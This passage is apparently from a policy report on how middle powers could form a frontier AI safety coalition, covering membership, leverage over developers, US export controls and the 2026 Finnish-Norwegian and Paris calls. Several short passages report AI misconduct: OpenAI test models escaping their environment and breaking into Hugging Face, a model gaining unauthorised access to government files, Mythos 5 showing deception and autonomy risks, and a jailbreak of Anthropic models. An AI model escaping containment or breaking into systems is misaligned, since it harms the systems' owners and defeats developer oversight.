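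Nordhaus saw a related difficulty with climate change. His model does not include a catastrophic threshold, meaning a level of emissions beyond which the damage becomes unlimited. If there were one, he wrote, several different groups of countries might be able to keep the world below it, but the arrangement could break down if more than one country joined or left. He left this problem for others to work out.

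The weakest-link comparison fits some dangers better than others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that a halt must extend to all countries, because anyone who built a system much smarter than people at every mental task, anywhere on earth, would threaten everyone. The comparison applies less to cyberattacks, because a government that protects its hospitals and power stations makes its own citizens safer whatever other countries do. And one capable institute can sometimes help the whole world, for instance by publishing a good test for biological risks.

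The assumption that states are equal is even less realistic. Nearly all frontier developers work in two countries, so 18 careful states with no developers would hardly change the risk in the calculation above. The share of the industry a coalition covers is therefore a better measure than its number of members.

### How much of AI each group would cover

Three possible groups are worth comparing. The smallest economically is the 20 countries that signed the September call at its launch, plus the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 a day later. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the most important absentees. A second group would add Britain, France, Japan and South Korea to the 20. The third is the G7 (Britain,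 Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States).

According to ECFR, the United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, and in 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge models while all other countries together released 13. This limits the first two groups, because a group without those two countries could have at most about 10% of the supercomputing capacity and, on the 2024 count, 15% of the models.

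| | Frontier models | Computing power | Chip supply | Market, by share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September signatories | At most 15%, probably much less | At most about 10% | Dutch machines for printing the finest chip patterns | Roughly 15%, or 25% with the whole EU |
| The same, plus Britain, France, Japan and South Korea | At most 15% | At most about 10% | Also Japanese equipment and materials, and Korean memory chips | Just over 25%, or about a third with the whole EU |
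| G7 | Most of the American and Chinese total, plus some of the rest | Well over half | American chip design and equipment, Japanese equipment and materials | Around 45%, or just over half with the whole EU |

The market column gives rough estimates based on 2025 GDP, which is only a crude guide to what a developer could sell in a country. The smaller figure leaves out EU countries that did not sign themselves, such as Italy and Poland, because the Commission's signature does not commit them. The larger figure includes them and would apply if the EU made a coalition's standard part of its own law.

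A country's share of chip supply can't sensibly be reduced to a single percentage, because an advanced chip passes through several stages and a few companies dominate each one. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. So a country can matter a great deal while producing a small part of a chip's total value. None of the three groups includes Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. Many governments would hesitate to invite Taiwan to a meeting of states because they do not recognise it as a state.

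Adding Britain, France, Japan and South Korea increases the market by more than half and brings in two more stages of the chip industry, but it does not raise the upper limit on models or computing power. Japan and South Korea are probably the most valuable additions if the coalition wants influence over supply. Britain could contribute most to testing because it has one of the leading safety institutes. France is the easiest of the four to recruit because it has already signed the Paris Call.

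The count of models is from 2024, which is old for this field, and it treats every release as equal, although a single model that leads in cyberattacks may matter more than ten that do not. Still, events in 2026 give little sign that dependence on American companies has eased. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to disable access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The Indian Express, many officials in Britain and the rest of Europe saw this as a reminder of how heavily they rely on American suppliers.

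The G7 is well ahead on every measure except parts of the chip industry, but most of that lead comes from the United States. Without it, the G7 would have a smaller share of the world economy than the second group and no better access to frontier models. Much of the debate about membership is therefore about who leads the coalition.

### Who should lead

Supporters of a coalition led by middle powers want to reduce dependence on the United States and China. ECFR argues that a country that gets its AI through a special relationship with either power risks coercion later. It therefore recommends that the EU offer other middle powers access to its planned AI Gigafactories, supercomputing sites with up to 100,000 advanced chips, in return for fair payment and access to those countries' own computers. This benefit can be limited to members because the owner of a computer can decide who uses it.

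But the club ECFR proposes is meant to compete at the frontier, and if it succeeded, there would be one more developer to monitor. Countries that join for the computing power may also have little interest in safety rules. A safety coalition could share computers on a smaller scale, to test models rather than build them.

The Indian Express, citing CNBC, reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind argued for American leadership at a closed lunch with President Trump and other leaders at the G7 summit in France in June 2026. Amodei wanted the countries involved to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, on the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and on a trade in chips and critical components that excluded China. Sam Altman of OpenAI had a somewhat different plan, for an international forum to set globally accepted testing standards and provide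 impartial analysis of risks.

An American-led group could offer the strongest benefit, access to the best models. At the same summit, G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" such access. In the example's terms, the United States can probably offer far more than 2.5. It could also regulate many of the developers that matter most, because they are subject to its laws.

This plan is weak because it depends on the current American government wanting safety rules, and Trump has come out strongly against them. In September, two days before the Finnish-Norwegian call, he vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, The Jakarta Post reported. A group led by his administration might form quickly around model access and controls on China but do little about testing. Members would also rely on a benefit that Washington can withdraw. Macron made this point about Mythos when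 he said nobody would pay for American models if they feared losing access at any moment. Amodei and Hassabis run companies that would gain customers and lose Chinese competitors under such an arrangement.

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, draft an agreement for a third arrangement, centred on the United States and China. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The two governments would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could add other states with significant power or leverage over AI. Changing the agreement would require only a few governments, so that they could act quickly, while the wider coalition would be open to as many countries as possible.

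This is the only one of the three arrangements that covers most of the danger from the start, and it follows Naím's method most closely. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries' influence to bring in nearly all other states, with access to AI infrastructure as an incentive and sanctions as a last resort. They acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to sign. Their draft would prohibit large training runs and much AI research, which is far more than either country has shown any sign of accepting. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials were discussing a much smaller step, a channel for communicating about AI concerns.

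A group of middle powers is the only one of the three that governments could set up without waiting for Washington or Beijing to change its mind. It is also the weakest, because it would lack 85 to 90% of models and computing power whichever middle powers joined. A government that mainly fears loss of control should treat such a coalition as preparation for an agreement between the two superpowers. A government that wants better testing, or warning of attacks on its own hospitals and banks, can expect useful results from a smaller group much sooner.

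Who leads a middle-power group also affects who joins it. Finland and Norway had the advantage that few countries see them as rivals. Chatham House wants Britain to coordinate the middle powers, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead work towards a global agreement. Britain would bring more expertise than either Nordic country, but it has signed neither of the 2026 texts, which makes it awkward for Britain to recruit others.

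### The charge of exclusion

Naím expected excluded countries to call small groups undemocratic. He replied that a few states could reach a deal first and then open it to any country willing to follow the rules. He considered any faults in this approach minor compared with the deadlock in large negotiations. The September call follows his advice to let other countries join later, since their leaders can still endorse it.

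Letting countries join later answers only part of the complaint. Latecomers have to accept rules they did not help write, and the first members have usually written them to suit themselves. Most countries that follow FATF's rules on money laundering are in this position, as are the developing countries that regard the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a cartel. The September signatories include Kenya and South Africa but no Latin American country and no low-income country. The poorest states are unlikely to build a dangerous model, but they will use models built elsewhere and often have the least protection when one fails.

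Open membership is also in tension with the members-only benefit. The benefit attracts countries because outsiders go without it, so those that cannot afford to join are hurt the most. In Nordhaus's results, for example, South Africa joined his climate club in only 45% of the versions with a tariff, compared with 88% for Canada, and was one of just two regions that often ended up worse off than with no club. Its economy relied so much on carbon that it had to choose between expensive cuts and expensive tariffs. The club still made the world as a whole better off, as Nordhaus had designed it to do.

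An AI coalition can avoid some of this by matching each country's obligations to the AI industry it has. A state with frontier developers would have to require independent testing, while a state with none might only need to name an emergency contact and report serious incidents. The second state would then have so little to do that a modest benefit, such as help from another member's safety institute, would make joining worthwhile. This is also fairer, because the founders would otherwise be asking a country to take on duties for a risk it does not create.

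Founders could go further and invite a few poorer countries before the text is final. *New Multilateralism* observes that few analysts have asked whether the growing patchwork of small groups is good overall, and governments outside those groups are likely to ask this more often. Inviting new members early would slow the work somewhat, though probably not much if they accept the aim. It would also answer the charge of exclusion better than a promise that anyone may sign later. In the Élysée text of the Paris Call, the signatories speak of AI that is "widely available to all", but only six countries signed it.

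The coalition should not admit every state that wants to join. If signing were enough, a government could join to get the shared computers or test results with no intention of following the rules. Test results can reveal how to misuse a model, so this is a security problem as well as a form of free-riding. The coalition could publish its conditions and apply them equally to old and new members, then give full access to sensitive material only after a country has met them for a year or two. Newcomers that qualify should have the same vote as the founders, since they take on the same obligations.

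## What a coalition can do without the United States and China

At a meeting in Ottawa on 16 June 2026, an AI policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Canada called for a pause in AI development. This is the strongest objection to a middle-power coalition. BetaKit reports that a policy advocate at the same meeting had just returned from California, where people working on frontier models at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate" and did not think they could rely on the American government.

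A coalition without the United States and China could not impose a pause on frontier AI development, because companies in those two countries train nearly all frontier models. But governments also want more limited measures from developers, such as testing before release, prompt warning of accidents or a delay while engineers fix a fault. To get these, a coalition could set conditions for selling AI in its markets, limit supplies that chipmakers need, buy AI jointly, offer skilled testers or share incident reports. However, its members depend on American models and chips, which gives the United States influence over them.

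### Conditions on market access

The European Union has the strongest legal power of this kind. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test for severe risks and reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

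The Commission needs no American permission to investigate a model, restrict it or fine its developer. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation or appoint independent experts to do one. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model or take it off the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

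These powers are only a few months old, so the best evidence comes from an earlier case. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. One middle power had changed a leading developer's conduct in a month, but the changes cost OpenAI little. A developer would lose far more by delaying its best model for weeks of testing, and it might prefer to leave the market temporarily. Meta, for example, kept some of its Llama models out of the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation.

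The Act is also much weaker on experiments inside a laboratory in California, because it mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market. Some of the recent accidents happened during such experiments. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount in *Access is Not Safety* how models that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

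Enforcing the Act strictly could provoke economic retaliation from the United States. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The EU would bear most of that risk, while countries such as Canada and Kenya would benefit from safer models without taking any action themselves. Other coalition members could share the risk by adopting similar conditions, which would also make it harder for a developer to avoid them by leaving one market. As a smaller step, the coalition could now negotiate a single confidentiality agreement for all its members, since the Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed an agreement to protect it.

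### Supplies for the chip industry

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply products that chipmakers cannot easily replace, and the Dutch company ASML relies on German mirrors and lasers for its chip-printing machines. The four governments already require licences for many of these exports, so they could refuse a sale without creating a new institution.

But a ban on new ASML machines would be a slow and clumsy way to influence an AI developer. ASML sells to chipmakers such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which also make chips for phones, cars and medical equipment in the coalition's own countries. These chipmakers could keep using their existing machines, so a developer might not notice the ban for a year or more, while ASML would lose sales immediately. The United States could also retaliate, because ASML builds the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and American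 law lets the US government control some foreign products that contain American technology.

Past use of these controls is not encouraging either. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chip and display makers needed. South Korean companies found other suppliers and developed their own supplies, production continued, and Japan lifted the controls in March 2023. The Dutch and Japanese governments did restrict sales of advanced equipment to China in 2023, but the United States had pressed them to, so their restrictions are little evidence of what they could do against its wishes.

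The position of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea is probably more useful in a negotiation, because the chip trade without China that Dario Amodei proposed at the G7 summit would need them. They could agree to take part if their safety institutes get early access to American models, a condition that would cost the chip industry nothing.

### Buying AI together

Governments buy AI for tax offices, hospitals and armed forces. If several of them negotiated one contract, they could require an independent evaluation before each major update, notice of incidents within a day and compensation if access suddenly ended. A small country could get terms that it could not get alone. Purchasing would be slower, because officials from all the participating countries would have to agree on what they need.

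Emmanuel Macron appealed to buyers' power when he warned that American companies could lose foreign customers. On 17 June, five days after the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, he predicted progress on wider access within weeks, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Washington did lift the ban on 30 June. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the reasons from the official letter, and they are all promises Anthropic made about security. Foreign customers may have influenced the decision, but there is no evidence that they did.

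The EU's joint purchase of COVID-19 vaccines let small member states buy on the same terms as large ones. But when AstraZeneca delivered far fewer doses than planned in early 2021, the contract could not secure the missing doses, and the EU went to court. A joint AI contract would be even weaker if the supplier's own government ordered it to stop supplying the coalition. Such a contract is a good way to get test results and incident reports from a company that wants the business, but it offers little protection against an American export order.

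### Testing skill

Developers let outside experts test their models partly because the experts are good at it. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic got free expert help and could tell customers that outsiders had checked its work, while Britain got an early look at what the model could do. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have both Fable and Mythos, a related model, before release.

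Of the options here, evaluating AI models is the cheapest way for a coalition to gain influence. Britain set up the forerunner of UK AISI in 2023 with £100 million, which is small compared with the cost of building frontier models. Few people can do this work, so countries have good reason to pool their experts. In May 2026, UK AISI announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to work together on good evaluation practice and share research findings.

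The tests can also reveal things that governments need to know. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report that Mythos 5 behaved alarmingly during cyber testing. The British institute said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

But developers decide whether to share an unreleased model, and the institute cannot stop a release even if it finds problems. A coalition has more freedom with models that are already public. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained files, and study it in detail. Members could test every important American and Chinese open-weight model without asking either government. They could also test commercial models as ordinary customers, though with less access and only after release. The results would still help a hospital or a bank decide what to use.

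### Shared incident reports

Sharing incident reports is among the first things a coalition could do. Each member would name an office to collect reports of AI systems breaking into computers, deceiving their operators or helping criminals, and to pass the important ones to the other members within a fixed time. A country that learned how an AI agent had entered another member's tax system could check its own the next day.

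Some of the information comes from victims, so the coalition would not have to wait for a developer to disclose it. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, four days before OpenAI, by its own later account, found out that its agents were probably responsible.

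Victims cannot report near misses that stay inside a laboratory or attacks they never notice. Only developers know about those, and they increasingly have to report them to the US government. Anthropic promised in June to report malicious activity to the government. In October, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents with their models, according to Rozen, in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. The EU will get some reports under its AI Act. Other members of a coalition would need their own laws, or an agreement that the EU or the United States will pass reports on to them.

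Sharing also has drawbacks for the victims. A ministry that reports a break-in admits that its defences failed, and a detailed report could help the next attacker. Members would need to let one another report in confidence, at least until engineers had fixed the weakness.

### When Washington withholds access

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was on general sale with safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a limited group. Anthropic responded by switching both off for all customers, including Americans. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's analysis, calls this the first known American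 use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. After watching a demonstration, the company said the technique had found only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also think the government's reason was overstated.

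On 2 June, Anthropic had let organisations including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency use Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in their own systems, but they lost access ten days later. The ban ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the US government on procedures for future models. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch", Sobhan reports.

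#### Trusted partners

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, while the ban was in force. At the opening dinner, several delegations asked Lutnick about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", according to diplomats quoted in The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*. These partners, which could be countries or companies, would use the models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China. Ursula von der Leyen told the leaders at lunch that European use of the best models was in both sides' interest. In their joint statement, the leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI and asked officials to study its effects on finance, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

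The ban ended two weeks later, which removed the immediate need for an exemption, but the idea could easily return. Washington would choose the partners, so each government in a coalition would have a reason to negotiate alone and avoid criticising American policy. The coalition could respond by asking for access on the same terms for all its members, but the most favoured members would then give up an advantage for the sake of the others.

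#### The block on Britain's institute

Britain probably had the strongest claim of any country to be a trusted partner, but it still lost early access to new models. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. That week, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the UN promoting the institute as a leader in AI safety.

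A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. That is reasonable for a model that is good at finding security flaws, and a short delay would do little harm if Britain could still finish its tests before release. The institute had also kept some access. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

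The United States reversed its policy within three weeks. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that the institute would again have access to the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the agreement would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that he planned to argue for more British technology in a speech.

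Few coalition members could offer Washington a world-leading institute and a royal summit, so members should plan testing that can continue if early access stops. At a minimum, they should be able to test public and open-weight models. The episode also weakens the case for relying on one member's special relationship with Washington. If Britain joined a coalition and became its main source of early test results, a single decision in Washington could cut off those results for every member.

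Dependence extends to hardware. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced chips companies could sell to most countries, including some allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, according to Silicon UK's *US Revokes Biden-Era AI Export Rule*. Both parties have shown they are willing to limit other countries' access to AI, so a coalition cannot assume that the problem will end with the next election.

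### Building a frontier model together

Some researchers think middle powers should escape this dependence by building their own frontier models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo whose 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, contains the most detailed plan. They call mid-sized economies with substantial AI abilities "bridge powers". They think these countries must now either use American or Chinese models and risk losing access, or use less AI and fall behind economically and militarily.

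The memo compares four options. Buying closed models is cheap at first but leaves the foreign supplier in control. Free open-weight models reduce that control but trail the best closed ones, by three months according to one part of the memo and by more than six according to another. Their developers could also stop publishing them if governments came to see them as a security risk. A national company is expensive, and several countries would pay for the same work. The memo therefore favors a partnership that shares the cost.

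Sharing the cost of training an AI model is attractive because that cost is large and does not depend on how many people later use the model, whereas the cost of running it grows with each user. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a companion article, compares training to writing a book and everyday use to printing copies. Countries could pay for training together and then each run the model on their own computers.

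| Year | Projected cost of a leading training run | Projected cost of a leading computer cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The partnership would need new models continually to keep up, so it would have to pay for more than one cluster and one training run. The EU has committed a little over €20 billion to AI computing, roughly the projected price of a single leading cluster in 2028. Its plans include five AI gigafactories. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the partnership could not match American spending in the near term, but they point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close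 to the frontier with less money.

A coalition without the United States and China would start from a weak position in hardware. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States and 231,000 for China. Distributed training, in which data centres in different countries work on the same model, would let members combine their computing power. It would also ease the shortage of electricity, since no single European site can supply enough power for a frontier training run. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon power, while other members could contribute larger computers. But Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that nobody has yet shown that the newest distributed methods work at the scale of the largest models. Most of the chips would also still be American designs,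 which the United States could restrict.

The plan looks stronger on people and data. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates how many a coalition could recruit, because it includes emigrants who don't want to return, such as a Canadian who has worked in California for 20 years. High salaries and a public mission might still bring some emigrants home. Most training data is already public, and members could share the cost of cleaning it and having experts label it.

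ECFR's proposed "capability club" is less ambitious in scale. Members would share the gigafactories and fund joint research into different approaches to AI, such as systems that learn to act in the physical world, in the hope of finding a cheaper route to the frontier. France and Germany announced a similar initiative in November 2025, with support from 30 leading researchers. A University of Surrey white paper, however, calls direct competition with the United States and China "all but impossible" because of their capital, infrastructure and talent.

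#### Another competitor in the race

The main safety objection to a successful partnership, like ECFR's club, is that it would add another frontier developer to monitor. Developers cut corners partly because they fear falling behind, and a newcomer would start behind and feel this pressure most. The governments backing it would have spent billions and would want results before the next election. Training a model in several countries would also give thieves more places to attack.

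Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey reply that a group of democratic states would have different incentives from a private company and could put trustworthiness ahead of speed. But they admit that a partnership would not favour safety by default. The memo gives some reason to worry about this, since its goal is for the partnership to reach the frontier and then "track or even surpass" it, which would be hard to do while staying out of the race.

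Their better argument is that a government which has trained a large model understands the risks in a way that a customer does not, and can decide which behaviour to reward in training. It would also have something to offer in negotiations with Washington and Beijing. A coalition could get much of that knowledge from a smaller model built for safety research, without trying to overtake anyone.

Governments that mainly want secure access to AI may find the full plan worth its cost. Those that mainly want safer AI should spend first on testing and defence, which are far cheaper and don't speed up the race. If they build a frontier model, they should give outside evaluators the same access they demand from American companies. Before training starts, they should also agree on which results would make them stop.

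### Which aims are within reach

The table sorts the main safety aims by whose agreement a coalition would need. The first group is more substantial than the Ottawa objection suggests, though most of its aims would protect members from dangerous models rather than stop companies from building them.

| Whose agreement is needed | Safety aim | What could still get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The coalition's members only | Test public and open-weight models and publish the results | People can already use the models by the time testing starts |
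| | Warn one another about attacks and accidents that affect members | Victims may not notice an attack or may hide it |
| | Strengthen the defences of hospitals, banks and public agencies | The best AI tools for finding weaknesses are American |
| | Set safety conditions for models sold in members' markets | Developers may leave, and Washington may retaliate; only the EU has strong powers so far |
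| The companies as well | Test models before release | Washington can tell American companies to refuse |
| | Learn about near misses inside laboratories | Companies may report late or leave things out, except where a law requires reports |
| | Get safety terms and notice of changes in joint contracts | An export order overrides a contract |
| Washington | Secure lasting access to the best American models | A later decision can reverse any promise |
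| | Delay the worldwide release of a dangerous American model | The US government has to share the concern |
| Washington and Beijing | Pause frontier development or limit the size of training runs | Either country may fear that the other will continue in secret |

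## Writing the agreement

Once founders know whose agreement each aim needs, they have to choose the document's legal form, decide whether companies can sign alongside states, and settle who can join later. Each promise needs someone to carry it out, a deadline, and a way for others to check that it is kept. The two main texts of autumn 2026, the Finnish-Norwegian call of 21 September and the Paris Call of 9 November, contain no deadlines and few such checks.

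### Declaration, technical arrangement or treaty

Leaders can sign a political declaration within weeks. Declarations work best for promises a government can keep on its own authority, such as naming an office to receive incident reports. They are much weaker when a promise requires a new law, because the leader who signs may not have the votes to pass one.

A technical arrangement is an agreement between public agencies, such as the one between the British and Australian safety institutes. Officials can include details that leaders would not want to negotiate, such as the format of a test report, and change them later by exchanging letters. But an agency can promise only what its own country's law allows, so two institutes that cannot demand models from developers do not gain that power by signing an agreement.

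A government cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. If one member commits a serious breach, the others may be able to suspend the treaty. But treaties take time. The landmine treaty took about 29 months from Canada's call to its entry into force, which was quick for a treaty but would be slow for frontier AI. Negotiators can partly solve this by putting lasting duties in the treaty and technical limits in a part that members can change more easily. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the new limits bind every member without another round of ratification.

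| Form | Who can sign | How members change it | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | States, companies and other groups | A new declaration | Aims, and duties that need no new law |
| Technical arrangement | Public agencies | Letters between officials | Test methods, reporting formats and contacts |
| Treaty | States and some international organisations | Formal amendment, or a vote if the treaty allows it | Duties that one state will accept only if others do too |

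A coalition can combine these forms. Leaders could sign a short declaration with a few firm commitments while their safety institutes agree on the technical details. If members kept those commitments for a year or two, they could turn the tested text into a treaty. A pause in frontier development probably needs a treaty from the start, because neither the United States nor China would want to stop if the other could legally drop its promise.

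### The September call

The launch list published by the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September has 22 names for 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. Unconfirmed reports have since added France and Austria.

The leaders make three requests, each to a different audience.

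| Addressed to | What the leaders want | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access | Who will make the testing mandatory, and what counts as enough access |
| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region | Where to send reports, which incidents are serious, and who pays |
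| UN member states | Work through existing bodies, and explore an institution that sets standards, enables verification and convenes states when models cross capability thresholds | What the thresholds are, and what the states do once they meet |

The signatories of the September call ask for action without promising any, so strictly speaking nobody can break it. Its most detailed request is to companies, none of which signed it. Governments can make testing mandatory by law, but none of the 20 that signed committed to doing so. The call asks only that the proposed institution be explored, and a single meeting in New York would meet that request.

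Some of the requests would be easy to check if someone took responsibility for doing so. A developer either publishes a safety protocol or doesn't, and an evaluator can report how much access it had. It is much harder to judge whether governments have "further developed" their common standards, since almost any meeting of officials would count as development.

One more sentence could have made the call firmer: "Each of us will, by 31 December 2026, name an office to receive reports of serious AI incidents, and will pass each report to the other signatories within 72 hours." Kenya could do this about as easily as Germany, and neither would need permission from a company or the US government. The leaders would still have to define a serious incident, but they could start with unauthorised access to a real computer system, which they already mention in the call.

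Finland and Norway wanted quick support in the week of the UN General Assembly, and the call's vagueness helped them get it from countries on several continents. Campaigners in those countries can now quote their own leaders in favour of mandatory testing.

In response, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. Canada had signed the call, but the call gave it no task that its AI minister, Evan Solomon, could have reported on. Prime Minister Mark Carney had spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. But when reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was taking a leading role in international regulation, he pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules for chatbots, and to $150 million for Yoshua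 Bengio's work on safer AI.

### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron's meeting on 9 November produced a longer text, with duties for governments, researchers and companies. Two governments that signed it have published different lists of signatories.

| | Canadian list | Dutch list |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone |
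| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None |

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The six-state list is more likely to be right, because dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*, which draws on the French presidency's announcement, also has six states signing and places the other three among the participants. Dutch officials may have copied the attendance list. However, Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan as an endorser,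 and the Canadian office was still updating its list, so one or more of the three could have signed late.

Even the wording differs between versions. In those from the Élysée and the Dutch government, participants agree on the urgency of results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification, but the Canadian version leaves out verification. Canada published its text about an hour before the Élysée did, so it may have used an earlier draft. Treaties avoid such confusion by naming a depositary, a government or organisation that keeps the official text and the list of members. A declaration can name one too, with almost no extra work.

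US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and representatives of the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, took part without signing. dpa-AFX found no EU officials on the list of participants, although the European Commission had signed the September call and enforces the AI Act. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. If Japan did hesitate, this could be why.

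#### What the signatories promised

The main promises differ a good deal in strength.

| Who | Promise | How firm | How anyone would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments, researchers and developers | Create a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks | Firm | They publish the framework |
| The same | Publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and create a public repository | Firm, but without a definition of "non-sensitive" | The repository opens and fills up |
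| The same | Ensure compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Firm where such standards exist | Authorities and outside evaluators check |
| Developers | Disclose what their models can do, their limits and their known risks | Firm | Outside testers compare the disclosures with their own findings |
| Developers | Support independent evaluation | Weak: only where appropriate | Evaluators report refusals |
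| Developers | Be able to shut down models under their control | Firm | An outsider watches a drill |
| Governments | Clarify legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Weak: they recognise the need | They change their laws |
| Governments | Give whistleblowers confidential channels and protect them from retaliation | Firm | The channels open, and people use them safely |
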